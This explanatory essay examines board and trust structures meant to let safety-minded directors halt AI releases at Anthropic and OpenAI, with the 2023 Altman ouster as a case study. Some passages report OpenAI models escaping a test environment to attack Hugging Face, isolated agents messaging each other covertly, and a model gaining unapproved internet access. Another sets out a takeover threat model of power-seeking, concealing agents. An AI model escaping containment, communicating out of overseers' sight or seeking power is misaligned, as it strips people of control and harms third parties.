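| Class | Main holders | Share in profits | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, and the co-founders | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
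| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires |

The general vote decides most stockholder matters, including the election of the three directors the Trust doesn't choose. The founders can therefore fill all three seats if they agree. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that if most of them can't agree, their single Class F share follows the split among Class A votes. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the holding company for 90 days. The board would then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, an arrangement companies have used to slow hostile takeovers.

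Anthropic justifies the founders' share of the votes by saying, in the filing that KSL quotes, that the co-founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The arrangement protects them from investors who might want faster releases. Amazon and Google owned 14.6% and 13.4% of the company after the offering, but neither gets a general vote from its Class N stock. The arrangement also makes the founders harder to correct if their judgement is wrong. Public stockholders can't outvote them, so the Trust's four seats are the only possible counterweight on the board.

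The founders may also have some power over the Trust itself. In 2023 Anthropic expected most changes to the Trust to need the agreement of the trustees and of either the board or the other stockholders. It also provided a "failsafe" that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority was to grow as the Trust gained seats. The designers explained that an untested institution might have flaws, so someone had to be able to fix it.

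Critics saw the failsafe as a way to get rid of the Trust when it became inconvenient. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early post on the website AI Lab Watch, argued that Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The company had not published the size of the supermajority or the other terms, so outsiders couldn't check how much power the Trust had.

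Later documents answer part of this objection. In the charter as amended in September 2026, loops found nothing that let other stockholders override the Trust. Converting the Trust's stock into ordinary shares required the Trust's own consent as well as supermajorities of several other classes. Any way of dismantling the Trust from outside would have to be in the trust agreement, which was still private. A voting agreement that might bind the Trust in its choice of directors was also private.

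Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. If he is right, the investors early critics worried about are no longer the main threat to the Trust. Any supermajority of the general vote must include the founders, because everyone else together has only 49.9%. Employees could be an obstacle to overruling the Trust if they valued it, but not if they sided with the founders in a dispute.

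The power to overrule the trustees could affect them even if nobody uses it. Trustees who expect the founders and staff to take away their powers after a confrontation may choose directors whom the founders find acceptable.

### Whether the trustees are safety-minded

A majority of Trust appointees helps safety only if the trustees want to appoint safety-minded people. Frazier called relying on five individuals "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He also noted that the founders helped select the first trustees, which could help preserve the company's mission but raises doubts about the trustees' independence.

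Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Paul Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend, and Jason Matheny ran the research organisation RAND. The other three were Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action, Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US, and Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who became the chair. Only Shah is still a trustee. Trustees serve renewable one-year terms and elect new trustees by majority vote, so the board did not choose Shah's current colleagues. However, the trustees must notify the board's nominating committee, which includes Daniela Amodei, before making appointments.

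The four current trustees have had distinguished careers, but none in AI safety. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, and Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve. Christopher Stubbs, who joined in October 2026, is a Harvard physicist who advises the American government on defence and technology. The October filing nevertheless describes a body with expertise in AI safety, as well as in national security, public policy and social enterprise. Christiano, who did build his career in AI safety, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September.

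Trustees from other fields may still take the risks seriously. Bernanke has experience of crises in which waiting for certainty did harm. When Anthropic announced his appointment, it described the Trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI, and Daniela Amodei stressed his judgement about workforces and economies. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) quotes her praise for Stubbs's willingness to follow evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field". That willingness would be useful if executives were assuring a trustee that a model was safe. But a trustee without technical knowledge of AI may have to rely on those same executives to learn whether the directors are doing their job.

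Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's move from trustee to management at Anthropic raises a different concern. As a trustee, Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, helped choose the directors who oversee management. He left that role in August 2026 to become the company's first chief global affairs officer.

There are innocent explanations for this. A former trustee knows the company's public purpose well, and may have more influence inside the company than he did outside it. Nothing public suggests that he was lenient with management in the hope of a job. But the Trust's design relies on trustees having no financial interest in the company, and that protection is weaker if a trustee can later take a senior position there. Other trustees may now wonder whether they could do the same, and a trustee who hopes for an offer from the chief executive has a reason not to appoint directors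 who would challenge the chief executive. A waiting period of several years between the two roles would reduce the temptation.

His departure also left the Trust with only three members until Stubbs arrived, while Anthropic was preparing its public offering. If the Trust elects directors by a simple majority, as it does trustees, two trustees could have chosen a majority of the board.

### Whether the directors are safety-minded

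The directors the Trust has appointed have mainly run or advised large organisations. When Anthropic announced Narasimhan's appointment, it said he shared its belief that AI could improve health and life sciences, and Daniela Amodei spoke of getting powerful technology to people "safely and at scale". Narasimhan's years in the drug industry may have made him cautious, but they may also have made him used to regulators making the final decision, and no regulator has quite that role for new AI models. Hastings's and Liddell's careers in business and government give even less indication of how they would vote.

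There is no publicly known vote in which the Trust's appointees opposed management. The clearest decision from their time on the board is the stock market listing, along with the charter that gave the founders their 50.1%. A safety-minded director could have supported both, because the listing raised a great deal of money and the founders' share kept new investors from taking control. The same director could also have worried about commercial pressure from public ownership. Since the individual votes are private, the listing is poor evidence about anyone's priorities.

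Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger from AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In his reading, the company will not slow frontier model development unless the rest of the industry does too. Companies and their lawyers write such documents partly to avoid lawsuits, so the wording may understate what the directors would do. Anthropic's six-week delay in November fits this more generous interpretation, though it may have been entirely management's idea.

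The available evidence suggests that between zero and three of the Trust's known appointees to Anthropic's board are safety-minded, and outsiders can't narrow that range much. Even three would need another vote to win on a full board. Two of the appointees, Narasimhan and Liddell, made up the board's safety and risk committee when the company filed in October, and there they could agree on a recommendation without the founders' votes.

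## The case for a small committee that can halt a release, and OpenAI's safety committee

A committee that can order a halt can stop a release that most of the board would have allowed, while one that can only recommend a halt needs the rest of the board to act on its advice. On this view, two or three safety-minded directors may be enough for a board of any size, if they sit on a committee that can order a halt.

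A formal power to stop a release also puts the burden of persuasion on executives, who must get the committee's approval before they can release the model. An executive with a launch date to meet then has a good reason to bring the committee thorough evidence.

The power to halt a release is more useful to directors who can judge the safety evidence. If they are told that a model's safeguards are adequate, a machine-learning researcher can ask which attacks the testers tried, how long they had, and what happened after the attacks that worked, while a retired banker can do little to check the claim. A full board also needs people who understand accounts, law and hiring, so it will usually have few AI experts, but a committee of four or five can consist mostly of people who understand the models.

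When the committee learns of a risk also affects how likely it is to halt a release. Suppose testers find in March that a model gives useful help with cyberattacks, and the company plans to release it in June. If the committee hears in March, it can ask for another safeguard with little disruption. If it hears in June, after the company has announced a date and customers have made plans, it can still refuse, but refusing will be much more disruptive and its members will be more tempted to let the release go ahead.

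### How a veto changes the count

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, appears to have eleven directors, five of whom probably sit on its Safety and Security Committee. The table shows the chance that a motion to halt a release passes on a board of eleven, a committee of five, and a committee of four, the safety committee's size until September 2026. It uses the same assumption as the earlier seven-director example, that each uncommitted director joins the committed ones with a probability of 0.2.

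| Committed directors | Board of eleven (six votes needed) | Committee of five (three needed) | Committee of four (three needed) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 6% | 3% |
| 1 | 3% | 18% | 10% |
| 2 | 9% | 49% | 36% |
| 3 | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 42% | 100% | 100% |

Three committed directors always win on either committee but would usually lose on the full board. Expertise and early evidence could also make the other members more willing to join them. If each other member's probability of joining rises from 0.2 to 0.4, a single committed director on a committee of five wins 52% of the time instead of 18%.

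If a committee has an even number of members, it also matters whether its power is worded as ordering a halt or approving a release. On a committee of four, ordering a halt takes three votes, but two are enough to withhold approval. On a committee of five, either takes three votes if everyone attends.

### From advice to a veto

OpenAI's board formed the committee in May 2024 with much weaker powers. OpenAI (2024) announced that the committee would make recommendations to the full board, and that its first task was a 90-day review of the company's safety processes. Its first members were Sam Altman, the chief executive; three other directors, Bret Taylor (the chair), Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman; and five senior employees, including the chief scientist and the head of security. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined in June. Six of the ten members were therefore reviewing their own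 employer's safety, and Altman was the boss of the other five.

Altman left the committee that September, apparently to address concerns about conflicts of interest (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*). Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and the other members were D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. The committee also gained authority to supervise safety evaluations and to delay a launch until the company dealt with the committee's concerns.

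For the next year, the committee had these powers only because the board had granted them. They gained outside backing in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation and needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) makes the committee part of the Foundation, not the company. It requires the two organisations to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can also require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow the release.

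On safety and security, the agreement also allows the directors of OpenAI's company and the members of the committee to consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. An executive therefore can't properly argue to them that a halt would cost investors too much.

Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, says in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) that the deal envisions a "pretty active role" for the committee. But Kolter told O'Brien, in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (2025), that the agreements largely confirmed the authority the committee already had. Both descriptions seem fair. The committee's powers changed little, but OpenAI now has an obligation to California to maintain them, and the state can take it to court. The Foundation must give the attorney general advance notice of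 any material change to the committee's authority, although the agreement does not explicitly require the attorney general's consent.

OpenAI still has not published the September 2024 board resolution that set out the committee's authority, or the contract that gives it the approval right. Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026), written by staff of two advocacy groups that criticised the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has also never explained what it counts as a "safety and security" decision. The committee's approval right could cover every major training run or only the final release of a model.

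### How a release reaches the committee

The main steps in a release decision are public, though some of the details are not.

1. The Safety Advisory Group assesses the model under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's voluntary policy on severe risks. It judges which thresholds of dangerous capability the model has crossed and whether the safeguards are sufficient.
2. The group recommends safeguards to the chief executive, who decides whether the model is safe enough to release or leaves the decision to a delegate.
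3. The committee carries out what Kolter has called a "final review". Before that, it can ask for more information, and the model may have to wait for the answers.
4. The committee can let the release proceed, require further safeguards, or halt it.

It isn't clear whether the chief executive decides before or after the committee's final review. The order would matter because a committee that reviews a release before the decision can shape the proposal, while one that wants to halt it afterward has to overrule the chief executive in front of the staff who prepared the launch.

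OpenAI last updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, before the restructuring, and Not For Private Gain found that the framework leaves out the committee's power to require safeguards or stop a deployment.

The larger weakness is that a model can do harm before anyone proposes to release it. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Groups of AI agents that should have been isolated from one another had been exchanging messages since May. According to Not For Private Gain, on 27 June OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company patched it and resumed the tests three days later. OpenAI took a week after the attack to realise that its models were responsible.

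There is no public evidence that anyone told the committee about the warning signs. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the investigation, but the investigation began after the harm had happened. Members could not have used a power to halt a release in June, because there was no release to halt. The approval right might have helped, since the committee's remit covers developing models as well as deploying them, but only if members had known there was something to object to.

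Part-time directors also can't easily supervise systems that can cause trouble within hours. Under procedures that OpenAI adopted in August, its monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are supposed to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. A committee can approve such a procedure and check whether staff follow it, but it can't meet for every alert.

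In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, the company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training run of this kind on a frontier model. If the committee received those documents, it would see the evidence months before a launch. But someone would have to read them critically, and Not For Private Gain found no sign that the Foundation has staff to oversee the company. At a trial in May, Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that ensures safety.

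### The members

The Foundation has not published a full list of the committee's members recently. Its September announcement names only Kolter and the newest member, Paul Christiano. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman were members in 2024 and were still directors of the Foundation in September 2026, so the committee most likely looks like this:

| Member | Background | Vote on the company's board |
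| --- | --- | --- |
| Zico Kolter (chair) | Machine-learning professor | No |
| Paul Christiano | AI alignment researcher | No |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Yes |
| Paul Nakasone | Former head of US Cyber Command | Yes |
| Nicole Seligman | Former general counsel of Sony | Yes |

The agreement with California keeps the chair, Kolter, off the company's board. He can attend all meetings of that board and its committees, and he receives the papers its directors regularly get and anything else they receive about AI safety, without having a company director's duties. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) also lists a requirement that, within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors not sit on the company's board. Christiano, who attends the company's board as a non-voting observer, appears to be the second.

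The arrangement matters because almost everyone else serves on both boards. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that for directors in that position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". D'Angelo's position is further complicated because Quora's chatbot platform is a major customer of OpenAI.

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. He was later one of Anthropic's first trustees, and he advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced models for the American government. The OpenAI Foundation says that in his government post he will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal does not limit what he can do on the committee.

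Christiano (2026) gives his reasons for joining in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He argues that AI companies may soon automate their own research, perhaps within months, though it could take several years. Automated researchers could then improve the systems that do the research, and progress might become very fast. Meanwhile, companies train AI agents to earn as much reward as they can, which might lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. If this process produced superintelligent systems without better alignment methods, Christiano expects that people would permanently lose control of them and that most people could die.

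He puts the risk of such a loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. (That implies about 6% in each of the second and third years.) He describes his estimates as subjective beliefs that show roughly how big he thinks the problem is, not the output of a model.

Christiano does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on course to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believes OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion", and he lists slowing development as one measure companies can take. He also wrote that his joining neither endorses nor criticises OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge every developer by behaviour they can verify.

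No director at either company has given a clearer public sign than Christiano of being willing to vote against management over serious harm, although none of his votes is public. Even if Kolter agreed with him, they would need D'Angelo, Nakasone or Seligman for a third vote. Christiano wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously the other members take these risks, which is some evidence that a third vote is available. But Kolter told O'Brien that the committee deals not only with catastrophic risks but also with ordinary security problems and chatbots' effects on mental health, so its members may disagree about which risks justify a delay.

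### Delays and pauses

In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. He answered the question six months later, as a witness in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. In testimony that Not For Private Gain quotes, Kolter said the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. He said that on many other occasions it had asked for more information before its final review, which also delayed the model, and that there had been no pushback.

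This is the best public evidence from either company that directors have changed what happened to a model. It fits the argument for a small committee, since the members mostly caused delays by asking questions and rarely had to make a formal request. A lone director on an ordinary board can ask the same questions, but the company can launch the model without waiting for the answers.

Kolter did not say which models the committee delayed, for how long, or over what risk, so his testimony doesn't show how much the committee's power matters. A two-day wait for a missing test result and a two-month wait over biological weapons would both fit his description. Executives may not have pushed back because they respect the committee, or because it has never asked for anything they badly wanted to refuse. Both formal requests were for delays, so there is still no publicly known case of the committee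 permanently stopping a model.

OpenAI made larger interruptions in August and September 2026, but it is not publicly known who ordered them. In August the company disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach "Critical", the highest level of cyberattack ability in the Preparedness Framework. The company kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, until 28 August. It uses "we" throughout the announcement and does not mention the committee.

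In September OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* later described the company's new safeguards.

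The committee may have ordered some of these steps, agreed to them, or learned of them afterwards. It could also have influenced them indirectly, if executives held a model back because they expected Kolter and Christiano to refuse it. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is the most likely example, because it concerned a release and came soon after Christiano joined. But OpenAI had other reasons to be careful that month. It had recently suffered an embarrassing security failure, and another release that went wrong would have hurt its business as well as the public.

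Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose when and how the committee used its authority. Dates would be especially useful. If the committee asked for more tests of a model and the company postponed the release four days later, outsiders would have some reason to credit the directors with the delay, even without a recorded vote.

### The letter of October 2026

The committee relies on employees to tell it about problems that management has missed or would prefer not to raise. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three of the people best placed to do this, the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They sent an open letter to the Safety Advisory Group, the Mission Advisory Council and the committee.

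In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny breaking the company's rules as they then stood. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an independent evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack, and the letter says OpenAI was still working out its policies for such contacts. Balesni had been seeking agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning easy to monitor, and says he discussed this work with board members and senior executives. Wang says she accidentally opened a sensitive email because the IT department had failed to remove her access to an executive's inbox, and that she reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking information to the press about a model design that is harder to monitor.

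OpenAI gave a different account in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, saying a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The two sides disagree about what the researchers did and whether the policies were clear. Outsiders would need to see the policies and the investigation to judge.

The researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, to avoid making its models harder to monitor, and to set clear rules for working with outside safety organisations. They also warned that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. If they are right, the committee has lost some of its early evidence, whether or not the three dismissals were justified.

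There is no public sign of what the committee did in response. It may have questioned executives privately or decided that the dismissals were a staffing matter outside its powers. It arguably has grounds to investigate them, because its authority covers the company's "safety and security processes and practices", and those processes depend partly on researchers' willingness to report problems.

### The majority behind the committee

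A committee's veto also depends on the board that created it. Unless the unpublished documents provide otherwise, a majority of the Foundation's directors, six of the eleven, can presumably change who sits on the committee. Nine of the eleven also sit on the company's board. The agreement with California protects the committee's authority and bars its chair from the company's board, but it does not guarantee any member's place. Directors who disliked a halt could therefore appoint members less likely to order one, without changing the committee's powers.

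The other directors would find it awkward to change the committee in the middle of a dispute. The attorney general would probably ask questions, employees would notice, and the directors would have to explain how the change served the mission. They may therefore tolerate a halt they would never have voted for. A small committee needs the rest of the board not to interfere, and it is easier to find six directors willing to accept that than six who would vote to halt the release themselves.

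## The case that no number is enough, and OpenAI's board in November 2023

A board majority, or a committee with a veto, can give a lawful order, but other people have to carry it out. Staff can leave, investors can withhold money, and executives control much of the information directors receive. At some companies, a founder can also replace the directors. Pessimists about boards argue that these people can defeat four safety-minded directors as easily as one, because an extra director gives the board no more power over any of them.

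People who argue that no number of safety-minded directors is enough mainly cite OpenAI. In November 2023 four of its six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He was back within five days, and three of the four left the board.

### Power outside the boardroom

Much of an AI lab's value lies in what a few hundred employees know, and competitors would gladly hire them. If these employees leave together, the directors still control the models and the company's name, but the work they wanted to make safer continues at competitors, where they have no authority.

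Investors and suppliers can have power without a seat on the board. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and supplied its computing power. Its 2019 investment came with approval rights over "Major Decisions", including mergers and changes to the company's structure, according to GeekWire's review of more than 200 documents from co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Such decisions needed the consent of investors who had contributed most of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85% of it.

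The prospect of more investment also gave Microsoft influence. Mira Murati, who became OpenAI's chief technology officer, wrote in 2022 that the goal people at the company cited most was $100 million in revenue. She testified that Altman told her reaching this target was important so that Microsoft would keep investing. The next investment was worth up to $10 billion, so a director who wanted slower commercial releases that year would have been asking colleagues to risk that money.

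Executives can also leave directors uninformed, and a board cannot delay a launch it doesn't know about, however many of its members are safety-minded. Two OpenAI directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, learned from screenshots on Twitter that the company had launched ChatGPT. McCauley found this "extremely concerning", while Toner said she was used to a poorly informed board. Altman responded that the release was a research preview of existing technology and that the board had discussed a chat product for months, but he acknowledged that he had probably not emailed the directors about the launch itself.

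### How four directors became a majority

| Director | Position in November 2023 | Signed Altman's dismissal | After Altman's return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | No | Rejoined the board in March 2024 |
| Greg Brockman | President and chair of the board | No | President, without a board seat |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | Yes | Left the board, and later the company |
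| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Yes | Stayed on the board |
| Helen Toner | AI policy researcher | Yes | Left the board |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Yes | Left the board |

Early in 2023 the board had nine members. Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd then left, and the remaining directors did not replace them. As a result, dismissing the chief executive took four votes instead of five.

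In his sworn testimony of October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*), Sutskever says that for at least a year he had considered removing Altman. He had not planned it, because it was not feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". This part of the story supports the view that only a majority counts, since Sutskever's concerns led to nothing while he lacked the votes.

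The pseudonymous commentator Gwern, whom Willison (2023) quotes, argued that expelling Toner would have given Altman a temporary majority, which he could have made permanent by appointing friendly directors to the empty seats. Gwern thought the directors knew this and so could not agree on anyone new. Gwern counted Sutskever as Altman's supporter, but in fact Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley would still have had three of the five votes without Toner, although Altman may not have known this.

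According to testimony, Altman wanted Toner to leave the board. In October 2023 she co-wrote a paper that described Anthropic's approach to safety more favourably than OpenAI's. She later said that Altman then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board (Fortune, 2024). Sutskever testified that he discussed her departure with Altman and supported it at least at one point, because he thought publishing the paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director.

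By then Sutskever was also talking to the three independent directors about Altman. They asked him for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever sent the memo using a form of disappearing email because he feared leaks. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear".

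### From dismissal to return

On Thursday 16 November the four directors signed the dismissal and told Murati that she would be interim chief executive. At noon the next day they told Altman, and OpenAI announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed Brockman as a director, and he resigned from the company within hours. Murati warned Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, only 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard. Nadella later testified that a director should have contacted him beforehand and that the board members he spoke to did not clearly explain their reasons to him, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*.

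By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. Microsoft estimated that hiring the whole team would cost about $25 billion, enough to match employees' pay and the OpenAI shares they were still waiting to receive. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports a figure of up to $29 billion from Nadella's testimony. On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. That night Nadella said publicly that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team.

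More than 750 employees, almost the entire company, then signed a letter threatening to quit and join the Microsoft subsidiary. Murati signed first, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). Sutskever also signed. On Tuesday night, four days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced that Altman would return.

The directors kept their majority even after Sutskever changed sides. Altman and Brockman were no longer on the board, so the other three directors still had three of the four votes. They could have refused indefinitely to take Altman back. This makes the episode much stronger evidence for the view that no number is enough than an ordinary boardroom defeat would be.

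The staff were probably less loyal to Altman than the letter suggested. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, signed it because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft. She thought Microsoft would be even less devoted to safety, according to her testimony in Sarkari Forms. Others may have worried about their shares, or about being among the last people left at a failing company, which became a more reasonable fear with each new signature. Nobody knows how many of the 750 would have left.

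### Why the remaining directors gave way

Toner testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus" about how best to pursue OpenAI's mission. She said it made the employees' threat to leave much more credible, which gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*).

Suppose the directors scored three outcomes by how well each served the mission: 100 for an intact company under a new chief executive, 60 for an intact company under Altman, and 20 for a company whose staff had moved to Microsoft. If they thought there was a 30% chance that the staff would leave, holding firm had an expected score of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20, or 76, compared with 60 for taking Altman back. If the job offers raised that chance to 80%, the expected score of holding firm fell to 36. With these invented scores, the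 directors should give way once the chance passes 50%, regardless of how many directors there are.

The result depends on how bad the directors think a collapse would be. Sutskever recalled a meeting where executives said that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent. Directors who scored a collapse at 70 would hold firm however many people threatened to leave. But Microsoft was offering to keep the staff together under Altman, with no nonprofit board above him, and a director could easily consider that worse than the staff scattering.

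Sutskever testified that over the weekend the directors held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed the idea, and remembered the other directors as much more supportive, Toner most of all. Toner publicly denied this, writing in a post that Marketing AI Institute quotes that she had not arranged the call and that he was wrong about the others' support. The talks ended quickly, which Sutskever attributed to practical obstacles that Anthropic had raised.

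In an interview that Fortune (2023) summarised, Toner also accused the company of using an "intimidation tactic" to get her to restore Altman.

### Who chose the new directors

On 21 November, while negotiating his return, Altman exchanged messages with Nadella and two other Microsoft executives about who should join OpenAI's board. An unredacted version of the messages came out at the trial. According to GeekWire, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, gave Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, a "strong, strong no". Nadella testified that he had objected to her and another candidate because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors.

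Altman proposed a board of Bret Taylor, formerly co-chief executive of Salesforce; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo. Microsoft's president thought Summers too risky, but Summers joined anyway. Nadella said that Altman had started the discussion and that OpenAI's board could have ignored his suggestions. Taylor testified that the outgoing board technically appointed the new one. The outgoing directors did have the legal power to ignore the suggestions and to appoint their successors, but they chose under the threat of a mass departure.

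None of the people Nadella suggested for the board had a background in AI safety. He testified that he proposed mostly general business leaders because he did not think safety was the problem. He thought OpenAI needed a board mature enough to keep the company from collapsing. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Campbell worried the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced.

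The outgoing directors got some concessions in return: D'Angelo kept his seat, Altman and Brockman did not immediately regain theirs, and the new board agreed to an investigation. Altman rejoined the board less than four months later. The safety committee that can now halt a release was formed after his return, and none of the three directors who left has sat on it.

### What the review found

The law firm WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people, reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown of trust between him and the board, not to concerns about safety. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the pace of development, the company's finances, and its statements to investors and customers were not causes either. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him.

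OpenAI published only this summary, so outsiders can't check the evidence behind it. The directors who oversaw the review, Taylor and Summers, had also joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back. These are reasons for some caution, but witnesses with quite different interests agree with the main finding. Toner said within weeks of the crisis that the dismissal was about trust, not AI safety. Murati testified that her concerns were "completely management related".

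Trust and safety did overlap in one respect, because directors who distrust the chief executive can't rely on what he tells them about risk. McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts" about Altman's word at a time when she expected the stakes for AI safety to rise. Toner has said that all four came to the same conclusion after years of innocuous-sounding explanations. She testified at trial that the cause was a pattern of behaviour, not any single act (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026).

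One disputed incident concerned whether GPT-4 Turbo had to go before the Deployment Safety Board, an internal review body. Sutskever's memo accused Altman of misrepresenting the view of Jason Kwon, another executive, on that question. According to TechYes (2026), Murati testified that Altman's and Kwon's accounts did not match and that she sent the model through the review to be safe. Sutskever admitted in 2025 that he had not known whether the review took place or whether Altman had opposed it. He had believed Murati and had not asked Kwon.

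The four votes are therefore poor evidence that any of these directors was safety-minded, since they were not voting on a dangerous model or a change to a safety plan. The episode tested whether a majority could remove a popular chief executive at short notice, and the removal did not last. That matters for oversight of risk because dismissal is a board's final sanction. If a chief executive ignores an order to halt a release, the directors may have to threaten to dismiss him, and everyone involved now knows that the last dismissal was reversed. But one crisis over trust can't show how employees would react if a board delayed a model and kept its chief executive.

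### Founders who can replace the directors

OpenAI's directors in 2023 had unusually strong legal protection from removal. The company they oversaw belonged to a nonprofit without shareholders, so no investor could vote them out. Directors at Meta and SpaceX have much less protection.

| Company | Founder's share of the votes | Who can replace the directors | Whether the board can dismiss the chief executive |
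| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2023 | None | The directors themselves | Yes |
| Meta | About three-fifths in 2025 (Mark Zuckerberg) | Zuckerberg | Yes, but he can replace the board |
| SpaceX | About 82.3% after its 2026 offering (Elon Musk) | Musk | No |

Zuckerberg's control comes from shares with extra votes, which Facebook (now Meta) gave to its early holders. Wang and Binnie note in Reuters that voting power became more concentrated as other early investors sold. If most of Meta's directors voted to stop a model that Zuckerberg wanted to release, their vote might delay it only until he elected directors who would release it.

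SpaceX became an AI company in February 2026, when it acquired xAI, which Musk also controlled. It listed its shares in June. SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, an amended version of its prospectus, gives each Class B share ten votes and each ordinary Class A share one. In it, SpaceX estimated that Musk would hold 82.3% of the voting power if the banks running the sale took up all the extra shares on offer, which they did.

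Musk's control of the board doesn't depend only on that percentage, because he holds most of the Class B shares. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large shareholders such as pension funds, objected in a letter (CII (2026)) that Class B holders alone elect 51% of the directors and can remove them. The holders keep this right as long as any Class B share exists.

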